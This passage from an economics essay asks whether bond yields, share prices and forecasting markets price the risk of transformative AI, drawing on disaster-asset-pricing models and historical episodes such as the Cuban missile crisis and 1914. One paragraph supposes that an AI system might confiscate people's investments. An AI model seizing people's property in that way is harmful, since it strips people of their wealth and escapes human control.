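| 0.8% | 0.2% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.71 |

Almost all of the narrowing happens between the first two rows, neither of which includes extinction. Adding extinction in the last row lowers both valuations but barely changes their ratio. The ratio changes slightly because shares pay dividends on many dates instead of one, and more of the value of AI shares comes from dividends in the distant future, which humanity is less likely to be around to receive.

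If the premium on AI shares shrank, it could be because investors thought AI was more likely to kill them, or only because they thought it was less likely to transform the economy. A large premium is equally weak evidence that investors feel safe, because they would pay it if they thought AI might impoverish them, no matter how likely they thought it was to kill them.

### Between poverty and extinction

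An AI disaster might leave some people alive and some debts unpaid. Its effect on a safe bond depends on three numbers: the fraction of the promised payment that arrives, the chance that the owner is alive to use it, and how many times as much she would value a dollar as in an ordinary year. If the product of these numbers is above 1, fear of the disaster raises the bond's price and lowers its yield. If it is below 1, the yield rises, as with extinction, where the product is zero.

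Partial default lowers the first number. The product is 8 if consumption halves, γ is 3, everyone survives and the government pays in full. If the government pays only half of what it owes, the product falls to 4, and the bond is still good protection. Fear of the disaster would push yields up only if the government paid less than an eighth. Barro judged that governments had partly defaulted in 25 of 60 severe contractions of the twentieth century, usually by letting inflation erode their debts. In his 2006 calculations, raising the chance of default in a disaster from 30% to 40% lifts the expected real return on government bills from 2.9% to 3.5%.

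Default through inflation would hurt ordinary bonds but not TIPS, provided the government kept adjusting the payments honestly. Fear of it should make TIPS more valuable relative to ordinary Treasuries. TIPS instead lost value relative to ordinary Treasuries around AI releases, so investors do not seem to have been worrying about that kind of disaster.

Confiscation can have the same effect on bond prices as extinction. An AI system, or a government that controls one, might take all of people's investments but leave them alive and as well fed as before. Barro's 2005 paper treats a general loss of property rights as equivalent to the end of the world when pricing assets, even though people go on consuming. A 1% chance of losing everything also has the same effect as a 2% chance of losing half.

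Comparing the prices of bonds and assets that are hard to seize could show whether investors fear confiscation or extinction. Barro suggests that gold, diamonds, Swiss bank accounts and people's own skills might do better than bonds in wartime. Fear of confiscation should make gold more valuable relative to bonds, but fear of extinction should not, because gold would be useless too. Skills would be poor protection in the case of AI, since AI might have made them worthless.

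Whether investors care about their heirs affects which risks of death lower the value of a future payment. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people who face a risk of their own death and a risk of human extinction, either of which can lead them to discount the future at a steady rate. Both risks matter equally to someone who cares only about herself. If each has a 1% chance of happening every year, a future payment loses about 2% of its value for each year she has to wait. If she cares about her children's spending as much as her own, only the 1% risk of extinction reduces the payment's value. A childless investor and a devoted parent could therefore value a 30-year bond differently even if they held the same views about AI.

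In principle, a bequest could keep M above zero after extinction if an investor cared about the AI systems that outlived humanity and trusted them to carry out her will. Andrews and Farboodi assume that investors don't think this way, and surely almost nobody who buys Treasuries today does.

Yields are hardest to interpret when a disaster would kill most people but not all. Suppose one person in ten survives, γ is 3, investors care only about themselves and the government still pays its debts. The effect on yields depends on the chance of surviving multiplied by how much more an extra dollar is worth to survivors. If survivors consume half as much as before, an extra dollar is worth 8 times as much to them, the product is 0.8, and yields rise slightly. If they consume a quarter as much, it is worth 64 times as much, the product is 6.4, and yields fall. If survivors' consumption would drop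 below about 46% of its old level, bond buyers who expected the disaster would accept lower interest than people who expected no catastrophe.

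## Whether errors about a one-off event get corrected

If bond buyers misjudge the danger from AI today, prices may still improve, because traders who understand the danger better should make money, attract clients and gain influence over prices. But this normally takes many rounds of trading, and transformative AI will arrive at most once. A separate problem is that it may leave nobody to trade afterwards. The 2028 US presidential election will also happen only once, but people who bet on the winner will collect their money and can bet it on something else. Traders who correctly predicted a sudden AI boom could do the same, but those who correctly predicted extinction could not.

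### Scoring forecasts

Anyone can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days when she gave a 30% chance of rain. If it rained on about 30% of them, and her other forecasts pass the same check, she is calibrated. But calibration doesn't prove she knows much. In an example from *Calibeating* (2022), it rains on every odd day and no even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

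Scoring rules also reward knowledge. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists it among the strictly proper rules, under which a forecaster expects her best score only if she reports what she believes. Without the squaring, she would have a reason to lie. If she believed the risk was 10%, she would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying so and only 0.10 for saying zero.

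After a single forecast, even a proper score is a poor guide to which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10% this year, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 1%. There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen and the second forecaster gets the better score. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability she gave to what happened. If the true chance and both forecasts stayed the same over fifty independent years, the first forecaster would have about a 97% chance of finishing ahead on this score.

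Seismologists have a similar difficulty with large earthquakes. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulated between 2,000 and 20,000 yes-or-no outcomes at a time, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a yes, to see how often a score could tell good forecasts from bad. The paper notes that researchers can do this before looking at any real data. Forecasts of transformative AI's arrival can be scored against only one real outcome.

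### A sceptic and a believer

The economist Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who were consistently better at forecasting would accumulate wealth, and that their forecasts would therefore carry more and more weight in the price. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the argument to him.

A market with two traders who have logarithmic utility illustrates this. Such a trader values doubling her wealth equally whether she is rich or poor, and she divides her money according to her beliefs. If she thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening this year, she puts 10% of her money on contracts that pay $1 if it happens and 90% on contracts that pay $1 if it doesn't. This is equivalent to the Kelly formula that Brown applied to Aschenbrenner's fund. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock prove in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012)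 that when everyone bets this way, the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth.

Suppose a sceptic with $9,900 puts the yearly risk at 1%, and a believer with $100 puts it at 10%. The price is then

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.09%,

so a contract on the event costs 1.09 cents. The believer spends $10 on 917 of these contracts, and $90 on 91 contracts that pay if the year is quiet. If the event happens and people survive it, she ends the year with $917. Otherwise she has $91. Each event multiplies her wealth relative to the sceptic's by 10, and each quiet year multiplies it by 0.91.

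| What happens | Believer's share of wealth | Price of the event afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 1.09% |
| A survivable event in the first year | 9.2% | 1.83% |
| Ten quiet years | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| Three survivable events in thirty years | 44% | 4.9% |

Even if the believer is right, there is a 35% chance that ten years pass without the event, which would reduce her share to 0.39% and move the price further from the truth. If the event is survivable and can recur, she has a good chance of recovering, because one event makes up for about 24 years without one. At a true risk of 10% a year, she would typically need about 32 years to become as rich as the sceptic.

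The other trader's loss of influence after ten quiet years is reasonable, because such a decade is 2.6 times as likely if the sceptic is right. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that wealth moves between the traders exactly as Bayes' rule would shift confidence between competing theories. They simulated 100 traders with random beliefs betting 150 times on an event with a 50% chance. The price closely followed how often the event had happened so far, although no trader changed her beliefs.

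They also prove that, over any series of events, the price's total logarithmic penalty can exceed a given trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's initial share of wealth. For the believer, this limit is ln 100, or about 4.6, which is tiny when spread over a thousand events but too large to be useful for a single one. If the event happens in the first year, the penalty is 4.5 for the price and 2.3 for the believer, so the gap is less than half the limit even though the market was badly wrong.

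The price is a simple average of beliefs only under this kind of utility. With exponential utility, *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) finds that the price settles at a geometric mean. If two equally influential traders believe 1% and 10%, the price would be about 3%, compared with a simple average of 5.5%.

### When accurate traders win

Economists have proved Cootner's argument for much more general markets, under certain conditions. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that accurate forecasters eventually drive out inaccurate ones if all traders are equally patient and choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to economies with complete markets, in which traders can buy a contract on every possible future. They found that survival depends only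 on patience and beliefs, not on how cautious a trader is. As they note in their 2007 survey, this finding requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed bounds.

In a companion paper for traders with fixed beliefs, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy into a survival index:

index = ln β − I.

Here β measures patience and I is the average extra logarithmic penalty per year from a trader's errors. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually loses her whole share. If the true risk is 10%, a sceptic who says 1% has an I of 0.14. To survive alongside someone who believes the true figure, she would have to value the future about 16% more per year than that person does, which is hardly plausible.

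Smaller errors are much easier to survive. If the true risk is 2% and the sceptic says 1%, I is only 0.004, so being 0.4% more patient is enough for her to survive. If everyone is equally patient, a trader who correctly says 2% and starts with 1% of the wealth would typically need almost 1,200 years to catch up. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, similarly found that in a model of a growing economy, selection against wrong beliefs was "excessively slow", and slight differences in preferences could let an investor with persistently wrong beliefs dominate the market.

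The result can fail altogether when markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, over-optimistic investors bid up the price of assets. Accurate traders see that the assets are overpriced and save less, so their share of wealth shrinks.

### When the event ends the market

No exchange can complete the market for extinction, because the believer won't buy a contract she could never collect on. Instead, she saves a tenth less of her wealth than she otherwise would because she sees a 10% yearly risk of extinction, while the sceptic, who sees a 1% risk, saves a hundredth less. Her wealth relative to the sceptic's is then multiplied by 0.90/0.99 each year, as it was when she was losing bets. After ten years she again has 0.39% of the total, but this time no event can restore her share.

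While the market exists, wealth therefore flows from people who fear extinction to people who don't, regardless of who is right. If the believer is right, there is a 65% chance that humanity dies out within the decade. In the other 35% of cases, humanity survives and can see that she has lost more than half her influence.

A trader who considers extinction impossible does best of all. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley exclude traders who assign zero probability to something that can happen, because the event would eventually ruin them. But a trader who rules out extinction gains on everyone else each year it doesn't happen, and if it does happen, nobody is left to profit from her mistake.

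The example assumes that the risk is the same every year. Many people who fear AI expect the risk to grow as the technology improves, so they would not have predicted a catastrophe by now. Someone who put the risk at zero until 2030 and 10% a year afterwards would not have lost any bets yet, and the years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release are no evidence against that forecast.

### Clients who lose patience

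Selection also works slowly because most professional traders depend on other people's money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with a trade that looks riskless. Two identical contracts to deliver German bonds sell for DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will gain DM5,000 when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, she must pay the exchange DM5,000 to keep her position open. If she can't find the money, she has to close the trade at a loss, even though she was right about the mispricing.

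Her clients may make this worse, because they don't understand the strategy well enough to judge it and go by past returns instead. When the price moves further from its true value, the trade becomes more attractive, but the clients see only a loss, and some withdraw their money. Shleifer and Vishny point out that this can be reasonable, because clients can't tell a fund that is early from one that is bad. Lenders can demand repayment even sooner, as Aschenbrenner's banks did in July 2026.

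A fund that bets on a rare event would test its clients' patience even if people were sure to survive the event. Suppose it spends 2% of its money every year on the 1.09-cent contracts, and the believer's estimate of 10% a year is correct. The contracts add about 16 percentage points a year to its return on average. But there is a 59% chance that the event doesn't happen in the first five years, in which case the fund loses almost 10% of its money on the contracts and few clients would stay for a sixth year.

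Shleifer and Vishny observed that professional arbitrage was concentrated in bond and currency markets, where traders can work out values with some confidence and take their profits quickly. This helps explain why people regard the bond market as efficient, but it is less reassuring about how that market prices AI risk than it seems. A trader who thinks one Treasury bond is too expensive can compare it with another that makes nearly the same payments, but there is no similar comparison for a trader who thinks all 30-year yields are three percentage points too low.

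Small traders can sometimes get around these limits by persuading others. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes investors with little capital who spent heavily on identifying overvalued companies and then published their evidence. Other investors sold, and the companies' share prices fell. This works when outsiders can check the evidence and act on it soon, as they can when a company has falsified its accounts. People who fear AI have published their arguments for years, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in the same way.

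### Fears that have not come true

A long quiet period can also make a correct price look wrong. Suppose investors correctly see a 5% chance each year that a currency will lose 40% of its value. They will want about 2 percentage points of extra interest a year to lend in it. There is a 36% chance that twenty years will pass without a devaluation. An economist who studied those twenty years would find that lenders earned an extra 2 points a year for a devaluation that never happened, and might well call the market irrational.

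Economists call this a peso problem, after the Mexican peso, which traders in the early 1970s priced for a devaluation that didn't come until 1976. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that prices which allow for extreme possibilities can make markets "look flawed, even if they are not". Fear of such extremes can affect the whole economy as well as prices. *Non-falsified Expectations and General Equilibrium Asset Pricing* (Danthine and Donaldson, 1999) studies this by adding a very small chance of a depression to a standard business cycle model.

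If one percentage point of today's real yields compensates lenders for the chance that AI makes money useless, they have so far earned that point without suffering the loss it covers. When lenders demand extra yield for the risk of a devaluation, economists can eventually check whether it was justified, because they can include a devaluation in their data and recalculate the average return. They will never have data that include human extinction, so bond yields would always look right if they ignored that risk completely and too high if they allowed for it accurately.

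### Paying to find out

Correcting an error also requires someone to do the research. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that prices cannot reflect all information if collecting it costs money. If prices did, people could learn everything from them for free, and nobody would recover the cost of research. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information and research would become profitable again. In the model, the market settles between these extremes, where informed traders earn just enough to cover their costs.

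Part of an asset's payoff in this model is predictable by research and the rest is not. Let n be the variation in the predictable part divided by the variation in the rest, c the cost of the research and a the traders' dislike of risk. The squared correlation between the price and what researchers know is then

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

"On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets" (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) measures how informative a price is by the squared correlation between the price and what informed traders know. This measure is 1 if the price reveals everything they know and 0 if it reveals nothing. It depends on traders' risk aversion, a, and the cost of research, c. With 2ac equal to 0.1, it is 0.89 when research can predict half the variation in the payoff, and 0.47 when research can predict a sixth. When research can predict less than about 9.5%, it isn't worth buying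 and the price reveals none of it.

A bank analyst who improves her method of forecasting company earnings can reuse it every quarter. Research on a one-off event has fewer past cases to draw on and fewer chances to earn back its cost, so the price may fail to reflect the event simply because more research isn't worth the money.

The model also depends on repetition because uninformed traders learn what prices mean by watching many prices and the payoffs that follow them. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that this learning is complete. If an event has never happened, nobody can know from experience whether a rise in yields means informed traders are worried about it.

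### Related events that do repeat

Every election is a one-off event, but traders can bet on many elections. Suppose a contract on a candidate costs 50 cents and a trader correctly puts the chance at 60%. If she bets like the believer, a win makes her 20% richer. Starting with 1% of the money, she would need about 228 such elections to have as much as the traders who put the chance at 50%. That would take more than 900 years if she bet only on American presidential elections. She could get there sooner by also betting on senators, governors and foreign parliaments, because whatever makes her good at predicting one election probably helps with the others.

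Traders can also bet on many smaller questions about AI, such as whether a laboratory's revenue will double or how much companies will spend on data centres. If the believer correctly puts the probability at 60% and the sceptic puts it at 50% on just five such questions a year, her winnings slightly outweigh what she loses through her fear of extinction. With ten questions a year, her share would typically grow from 1% to about 2.8% in a decade. People who expected rapid AI progress and bought chipmakers' shares have gained influence in much the same way.

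When investors profit from correctly predicting AI's progress, their views gain influence over prices. This corrects the pricing of AI risk only if those investors are also right about AI's dangers. An investor who bought Nvidia early because she expected AI to be powerful and harmless is now rich, so her optimism about safety carries more weight in the market, even though it has not been tested.

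*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The tournament showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify forecasters who do much better than others, the best of whom are known as superforecasters. Nobody can check calibration on artificial general intelligence directly, so the report recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, giving more weight to forecasters who do well. It says that extending this method to distant questions remains an open problem.

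In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Participants' accuracy on these questions barely correlated with how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. If the more accurate forecasters had given higher or lower estimates than the rest, investors would have had a reason to adjust their own in the same direction. The result is provisional because 38 questions are few and the longer-term ones begin to resolve in 2030.

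The superforecasters did particularly badly on AI. Across four benchmarks, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But all four questions were about the same rapid improvement, so they count as fewer than four independent tests.

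Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The rule had the same advantage as the sceptic in the two-trader market, and one serious catastrophe could have reversed the ranking.

The organisers had no outcomes yet against which to score forecasts on distant questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they sometimes rewarded participants for accurately predicting their peers' forecasts instead. Participants can receive such a reward within their lifetimes, but it favours those who understand prevailing opinion. A forecaster who had noticed a danger that everyone else had missed would therefore earn more by predicting the others' mistaken forecasts than by correcting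 them.

Forecasting is also becoming cheaper, which should make prices more informative in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compared AI models with superforecasters on a benchmark that scores forecasts once the answers are known. But Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August had reliably outperformed the market prices they were given. These questions are resolved soon enough to score, so the result supports market efficiency where feedback is plentiful.

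A single profit can also be large enough to pay for research. A fund that has sold short $1 billion of 30-year Treasuries gains about $130 million if their yield rises by one percentage point. A $5 million research team would pay for itself by raising the fund's chance of catching such a move by four percentage points, even if the opportunity never came again. The fund can also profit before transformative AI arrives, because the yield moves as news convinces other investors that it is coming. This argument works well for an AI boom, but it applies to extinction only if investors see it coming.

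### What one outcome can show

Suppose a market puts the chance of an event at 1%, and the event happens. The price may have been right, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. But the event was ten times as likely to happen if its true chance was 10%, so an observer who had thought 1% and 10% equally plausible should now favour 10% by ten to one. If she had instead been 99% sure that the chance was 1% rather than 10%, she should still be about 91% sure.

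If the event doesn't happen, she learns much less, because that outcome has a probability of 99% on one view and 90% on the other. A price of 50% is even harder to fault. Either outcome has a probability of one half at that price, so the result favors even a forecaster who was certain of the right answer by only two to one over the price.

Beliefs about transformative AI differ enough that a single outcome can be informative. Suppose one investor gives explosive growth by 2036 a 50% chance and another gives it 5%. Explosive growth by then would favour the first investor's estimate by ten to one, but its absence would favour the second's by only 1.9 to one, and the first investor could fairly say she had thought that outcome equally likely.

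Records of what traders did beforehand may be more useful than the outcome for judging how well the market priced the risk. A catastrophe could have been bad luck if banks had studied the risk carefully and estimated it at 1%. But if no bank had studied it, the price contained little information about the risk, even if the catastrophe never came. Researchers can look for such records now, before any catastrophe, which some forecasters expect would kill everyone.

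## How markets priced earlier catastrophes and near misses

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy told Americans on television that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He announced a naval blockade of the island and said he would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war to get the missiles removed. Two countries with nuclear weapons had never fought a war. US shares fell 2.63% the day after the speech. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, and the blockade ended on 20 November.

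The one-day fall in share prices during the Cuban missile crisis looks small for the most dangerous week of the Cold War. Shares had fallen further, by 6.95%, on 28 May 1962, for reasons that are still unclear. But the size of a one-day fall doesn't show whether investors feared nuclear attack or only higher taxes and a war economy.

### Companies in likely targets

Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves through Wall Street?*, separated these fears by comparing companies headquartered in different places. Government war games and opinion polls pointed to the largest cities as likely targets, so fear of attack should have hurt companies based there more than others. Finer used annual reports to locate the headquarters of 601 listed companies, 387 of them in the ten most populous metropolitan areas and 214 elsewhere.

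On the day after the address, shares in the big-city companies fell 0.73 percentage points more than the rest, after adjusting for each company's industry and how its shares usually moved with the market. The gap was almost four times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. Among the larger half of companies, the gap was 0.99 points.

How the gap later changed also suggests that investors were thinking about attack. It lasted until 8 November, when the Defense Department published photographs of the Soviets removing the missiles, and narrowed sharply the next day. Among smaller companies, by contrast, the gap was slight at first, grew to more than a point by 8 November and did not close. Finer suggests that investors already knew where large companies were based and learned about the smaller ones during the crisis, though the smaller companies' gap may have begun to open before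 Kennedy spoke.

To check that the result wasn't luck, he randomly assigned companies to big cities 1,000 times. Very few of these trials, and few other days in a span of 1,000 trading days, produced a gap as large. However, big-city companies also tended to do worse on other days when the whole market fell, so part of the gap may be unrelated to missiles. Headquarters are also a rough guide to where a company's factories and customers are, which probably makes the measured gap too small.

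The gap reflects both how much likelier investors thought war had become and how much more they expected big-city companies to lose. A rise of 9 percentage points in the chance of war would imply that investors expected war to destroy an extra 8% of a big-city company's value, while a rise of 2 points would imply an extra 37%. Share prices alone can't distinguish these cases, so Finer turned to opinion polls.

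### What Americans expected from a nuclear war

During tense periods of the Cold War, almost half of Gallup's American respondents thought another world war was likely within five years, and most expected it to involve nuclear weapons. In 1963, most thought their own chance of surviving a nuclear war was 50% or less, yet a majority in another survey that year believed the country could recover. An investor with those beliefs had reason to care which companies would survive a war, because she or her heirs might collect the returns.

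Finer used the polls to build a model in which relations between the superpowers are good, tense or in crisis, and nuclear war can start only during a crisis. Seven crises between July 1953 and July 1965 involved at least a veiled nuclear threat, and they lasted 0.30 years on average. From the polls he inferred that a typical investor saw a 15% chance of nuclear war within five years when relations were good and 25% when they were tense. The model fits these figures only if war breaks out at a rate of 0.30 a year during a crisis, which gives each crisis about a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war.

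The 15% and 25% figures depend heavily on assumptions about how people's estimates were distributed, because the polls mostly asked whether war was likely rather than how likely it was. When relations were good, about 9% of college graduates appeared to think nuclear war likely within five years. Finer assumed that a third of people put the chance at zero and that everyone else's estimates followed a particular curve, then took the median, so a different curve would have given a different result.

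He then asked how risk-averse investors must have been for these beliefs to produce a fall of only 2.63%. The answer depends on how much consumption survivors would have lost. The last two columns below follow from the rule that risk aversion determines how much more people value an extra dollar when they are poorer.

| Survivors' loss of consumption | Risk aversion (γ) that fits the market | Value of an extra dollar after the war, at that γ | Value of an extra dollar if γ were 4 |
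|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 4 times normal | 16 times normal |
| 75% | 1.62 | 9 times normal | 256 times normal |
| 90% | 1.41 | 26 times normal | 10,000 times normal |

Economists who study disasters usually set risk aversion (γ) between 3 and 6. Investors that cautious who held the beliefs Finer inferred from the polls should have sold much more heavily. He concludes that investors underreacted, that they were less cautious than economists assume, or that the polls are a poor guide to what the people who set prices believed. His data don't show which explanation is right. The third seems plausible to me because converting "likely" to a percentage is so uncertain.

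In the model, shares lose about 4.6% when relations go from good to tense, over 70% more than they lose when a crisis begins. This suggests that a crisis is a bad time to measure how a danger affects share prices. Researchers who study only the days around an AI release or a public warning could similarly miss most of the response if investors had been adjusting for months.

### Treasury bills during the crisis

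Interest rates during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 offer a rare test of whether fear of a final catastrophe raises them. If nuclear war had a hazard rate of 0.30 a year, its chance of occurring in any four weeks would be about 2.3%. If money would be useless after a war, a Treasury bill due in four weeks should then lose about 2.3% of its price, adding about 30 percentage points to its annual yield. On the day after Kennedy's address, the four-week yield instead fell by about 0.005 percentage points.

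The yield may have stayed flat because investors thought war very unlikely, or because opposite fears cancelled out. Suppose half of all investors would survive a war, consume half as much and, with γ at 2, value an extra dollar four times as highly. Fear of war would then lower the yield if investors expected the government to repay its debts in full, and leave it unchanged if they expected it to repay half. Finer similarly makes his model fit by letting the government repay only part of its debt. He adds that some people may hold government debt in wartime out of duty.

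So the flat yield is evidence that investors did not both see a substantial chance of war and believe money would be worthless afterwards. The polls suggest that few Americans held the second belief. The 1962 yields do not show how bills would behave if investors expected an AI that would leave no survivors.

### Canada and Mexico

Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, studied how share prices responded to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in the United States, Canada and Mexico, all within reach of the missiles. They collected the Canadian and Mexican prices by hand from newspapers. Canadian shares fell by more on eleven other days between 1960 and 1965 than on any day of the crisis, and Mexican shares rose on 23 October.

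Statistical tests give mixed evidence that the Cuban missile crisis affected US share returns. A test for sudden changes in the behaviour of returns picked out 23 October 1962 when it used data for 1962 alone, but not when it used data up to 1965. In a model that allows volatility to change over time, the crisis lowered the daily US return by 0.38 percentage points.

They put most weight on the worst 1% of trading days, when greater uncertainty went with much lower returns in all three countries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the worst 1% of about 550 days is only five or six days, and the calculation covers the whole period, not just the crisis. They also measure uncertainty by the kurtosis of returns over three days. Kurtosis describes how prone a series is to extreme values, but the standard formula gives 1.5 for any three different numbers, so they must have calculated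 it some other way, and it's unclear what their measure captures. Finer's comparison of cities is better evidence that investors were thinking about nuclear attack.

People may have reacted more outside the market than in it. Burdekin and Siklos cite a finding that birth rates rose nine months after the crisis in states closer to Cuba, which would make sense if people who feared death cared less about the distant future. Yudkowsky expects this kind of private response from people who foresee extinction, and unlike a trade, it doesn't require a counterparty.

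### When ignoring a danger is rational

Burdekin and Siklos observe that a trader who bet on a market collapse in October 1962 would probably have won only if the outcome also killed them. Ferguson (2008) argues in *Earning from History?* that investors could estimate what a conventional war would do to prices, but that a war with hydrogen bombs was almost unimaginable, so they did best to carry on as usual. He writes that if war had come, their portfolios would have been "the last thing on their minds".

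He also gives more practical reasons for the calm. The public didn't know that US bombers were on their highest alert of the Cold War, or that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons. Investors in London did buy gold, but central banks controlled its price. Currency controls in most of Europe made it hard to move money abroad.

A 2017 post on Econlib, an economics website, attributes the markets' calm to relative prices. A war that destroyed everything would give investors no obvious reason to value shares differently from cash. A new 0.1% chance of nuclear war within a year would also probably move share prices by less than 0.1%, too little to notice on an ordinary trading day. The post warns readers not to find this reassuring, because small risks add up. If every crisis carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through 69 of them without a war would be about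 one half.

South Korea has lived for decades with the threat of a North Korean attack. The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown* describes a $2 trillion stock market that such an attack could destroy. Most South Koreans cannot hedge against this, so many ignore it. South Korean shares are cheaper than similar shares abroad, but a researcher the article cites blames poor corporate governance. Share prices did fall when tension with North Korea rose in 2017, and the sharpest falls were in East Asia. The Econlib post suggests that investors may have feared a lasting quarrel between the United States, Japan and China more than nuclear war.

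Professional investors may also have feared for their careers, like Yudkowsky's bond traders. Finer suggests this mattered more than usual in 1962, because small investors were trading much less that year.

If investors had seen nuclear war as all or nothing, however, the location of a company's headquarters shouldn't have mattered. The gap between big-city and other companies suggests that some investors were considering how much would survive. That counts against Ferguson's claim that the danger was beyond calculation, although the small overall fall is consistent with it. In a human extinction, no city would be safer than another, so a study like Finer's could not detect fear of it.

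### The summer of 1914

Before the First World War, people widely expected a major European war to have drastic effects on financial markets, according to *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson 2005). The editors of The Economist thought it obvious that governments would have to borrow heavily and that interest rates would rise. Yet bond yields hardly moved for almost four weeks after a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary on 28 June 1914.

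| Government bonds | Yield on 26 June | Yield on 24 July | Yield on 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Only Austrian yields rose much before the last week. The British bonds in the table had no repayment date, so their rise in yield meant their price fell about 6%. By 1920 British government bonds had lost 46% of their value after inflation, even counting interest.

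Ferguson, who collected these yields, concludes that the war surprised some of the best-informed people in the world. He thinks historians have made it look more likely than it was by tracing its causes back decades. Several crises over Morocco and the Balkans had passed without a general war, and investors had paid less attention to each new one. In his view, they knew a great war was possible but had no basis for estimating how likely it was.

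Other evidence suggests that investors paid attention to the risk of war. Verdickt (2020), in *The Effect of War Risk on Managerial and Investor Behavior*, found that share prices in Brussels before 1914 fell when newspapers wrote more about war. Prices tended to recover when war was only threatened and to keep drifting down after a war began. Companies cut their dividends, arguably to build up reserves. An investor who had watched prices recover from several scares could reasonably have expected the same in July 1914.

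The economist Barry Eichengreen, replying to Ferguson, offered three explanations for a similar calm after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Disaster may have been unlikely, investors may have discounted it because the last one was long ago, or cheap credit may have pushed prices up more than fear pushed them down. All three could apply to 1914, when credit was also plentiful. If investors saw a 5% chance of a war that would halve the value of their bonds, prices needed to be only 2.5% lower. The fact that war then broke out can't show that 5% was too low an estimate.

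Most investors survived the First World War, but collecting on a correct forecast of it was hard. Vienna's stock exchange closed on 27 July 1914, the rest of continental Europe's had closed by 30 July, and London's and New York's closed the next day. London's did not reopen until January 1915, and the British government postponed most debt payments. A trader who had bet on falling prices might have waited months for her money. The safest way to profit was to own the right assets before the war. A British investor who moved everything into leading American shares on the eve of war would have been 47% better off on average between 1914 and 1923, after inflation, but Ferguson found little sign that many did so.

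Investors in the 1930s remembered the First World War, and they began selling German bonds in London almost as soon as Hitler took power in January 1933. French bonds started to slide in 1935. Money was leaving London more than a year before war broke out, and Ferguson thinks investors had priced in the war at least a year ahead. But one earlier war wasn't enough for them to work out what to buy. They had learned from it to prefer American shares, yet from September 1939 to May 1945 British shares rose 63% while American ones rose only 6% in sterling terms. Markets also didn't always react strongly to national collapse. Burdekin and Siklos cite research showing that the main share indices in France and Poland fell by less than 25% from their earlier peaks even as the two countries faced losing their independence.

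The outbreak of war in July 1914 resembles a sudden AI boom or crisis that comes after years of false alarms and leaves money still useful. It is a poor analogy for extinction, because people who foresaw the war could profit from it, though many did not try. If anything, 1914 shows that market prices can fail to reflect a coming disaster even when investors could profit from predicting it.

### Covid in early 2020

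Investors had more warning of the Covid pandemic than the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand had given them of the First World War. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and on 20 January 2020 Chinese officials confirmed that the disease was spreading between people. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, still reached a record high a month later.

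| Date in 2020 | Public information | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | China seals off Wuhan, a city of 11 million | 3,326 |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization declares an international emergency | 3,284 |
| 19 February | More than 2,000 people have died in China | 3,386 |
| 23 March | The US Federal Reserve promises to buy as many bonds as needed | 2,237 |
| 18 August | More than 170,000 people have died in the United States | 3,390 |
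| 31 December | Vaccination has begun in the United States and Britain | 3,756 |

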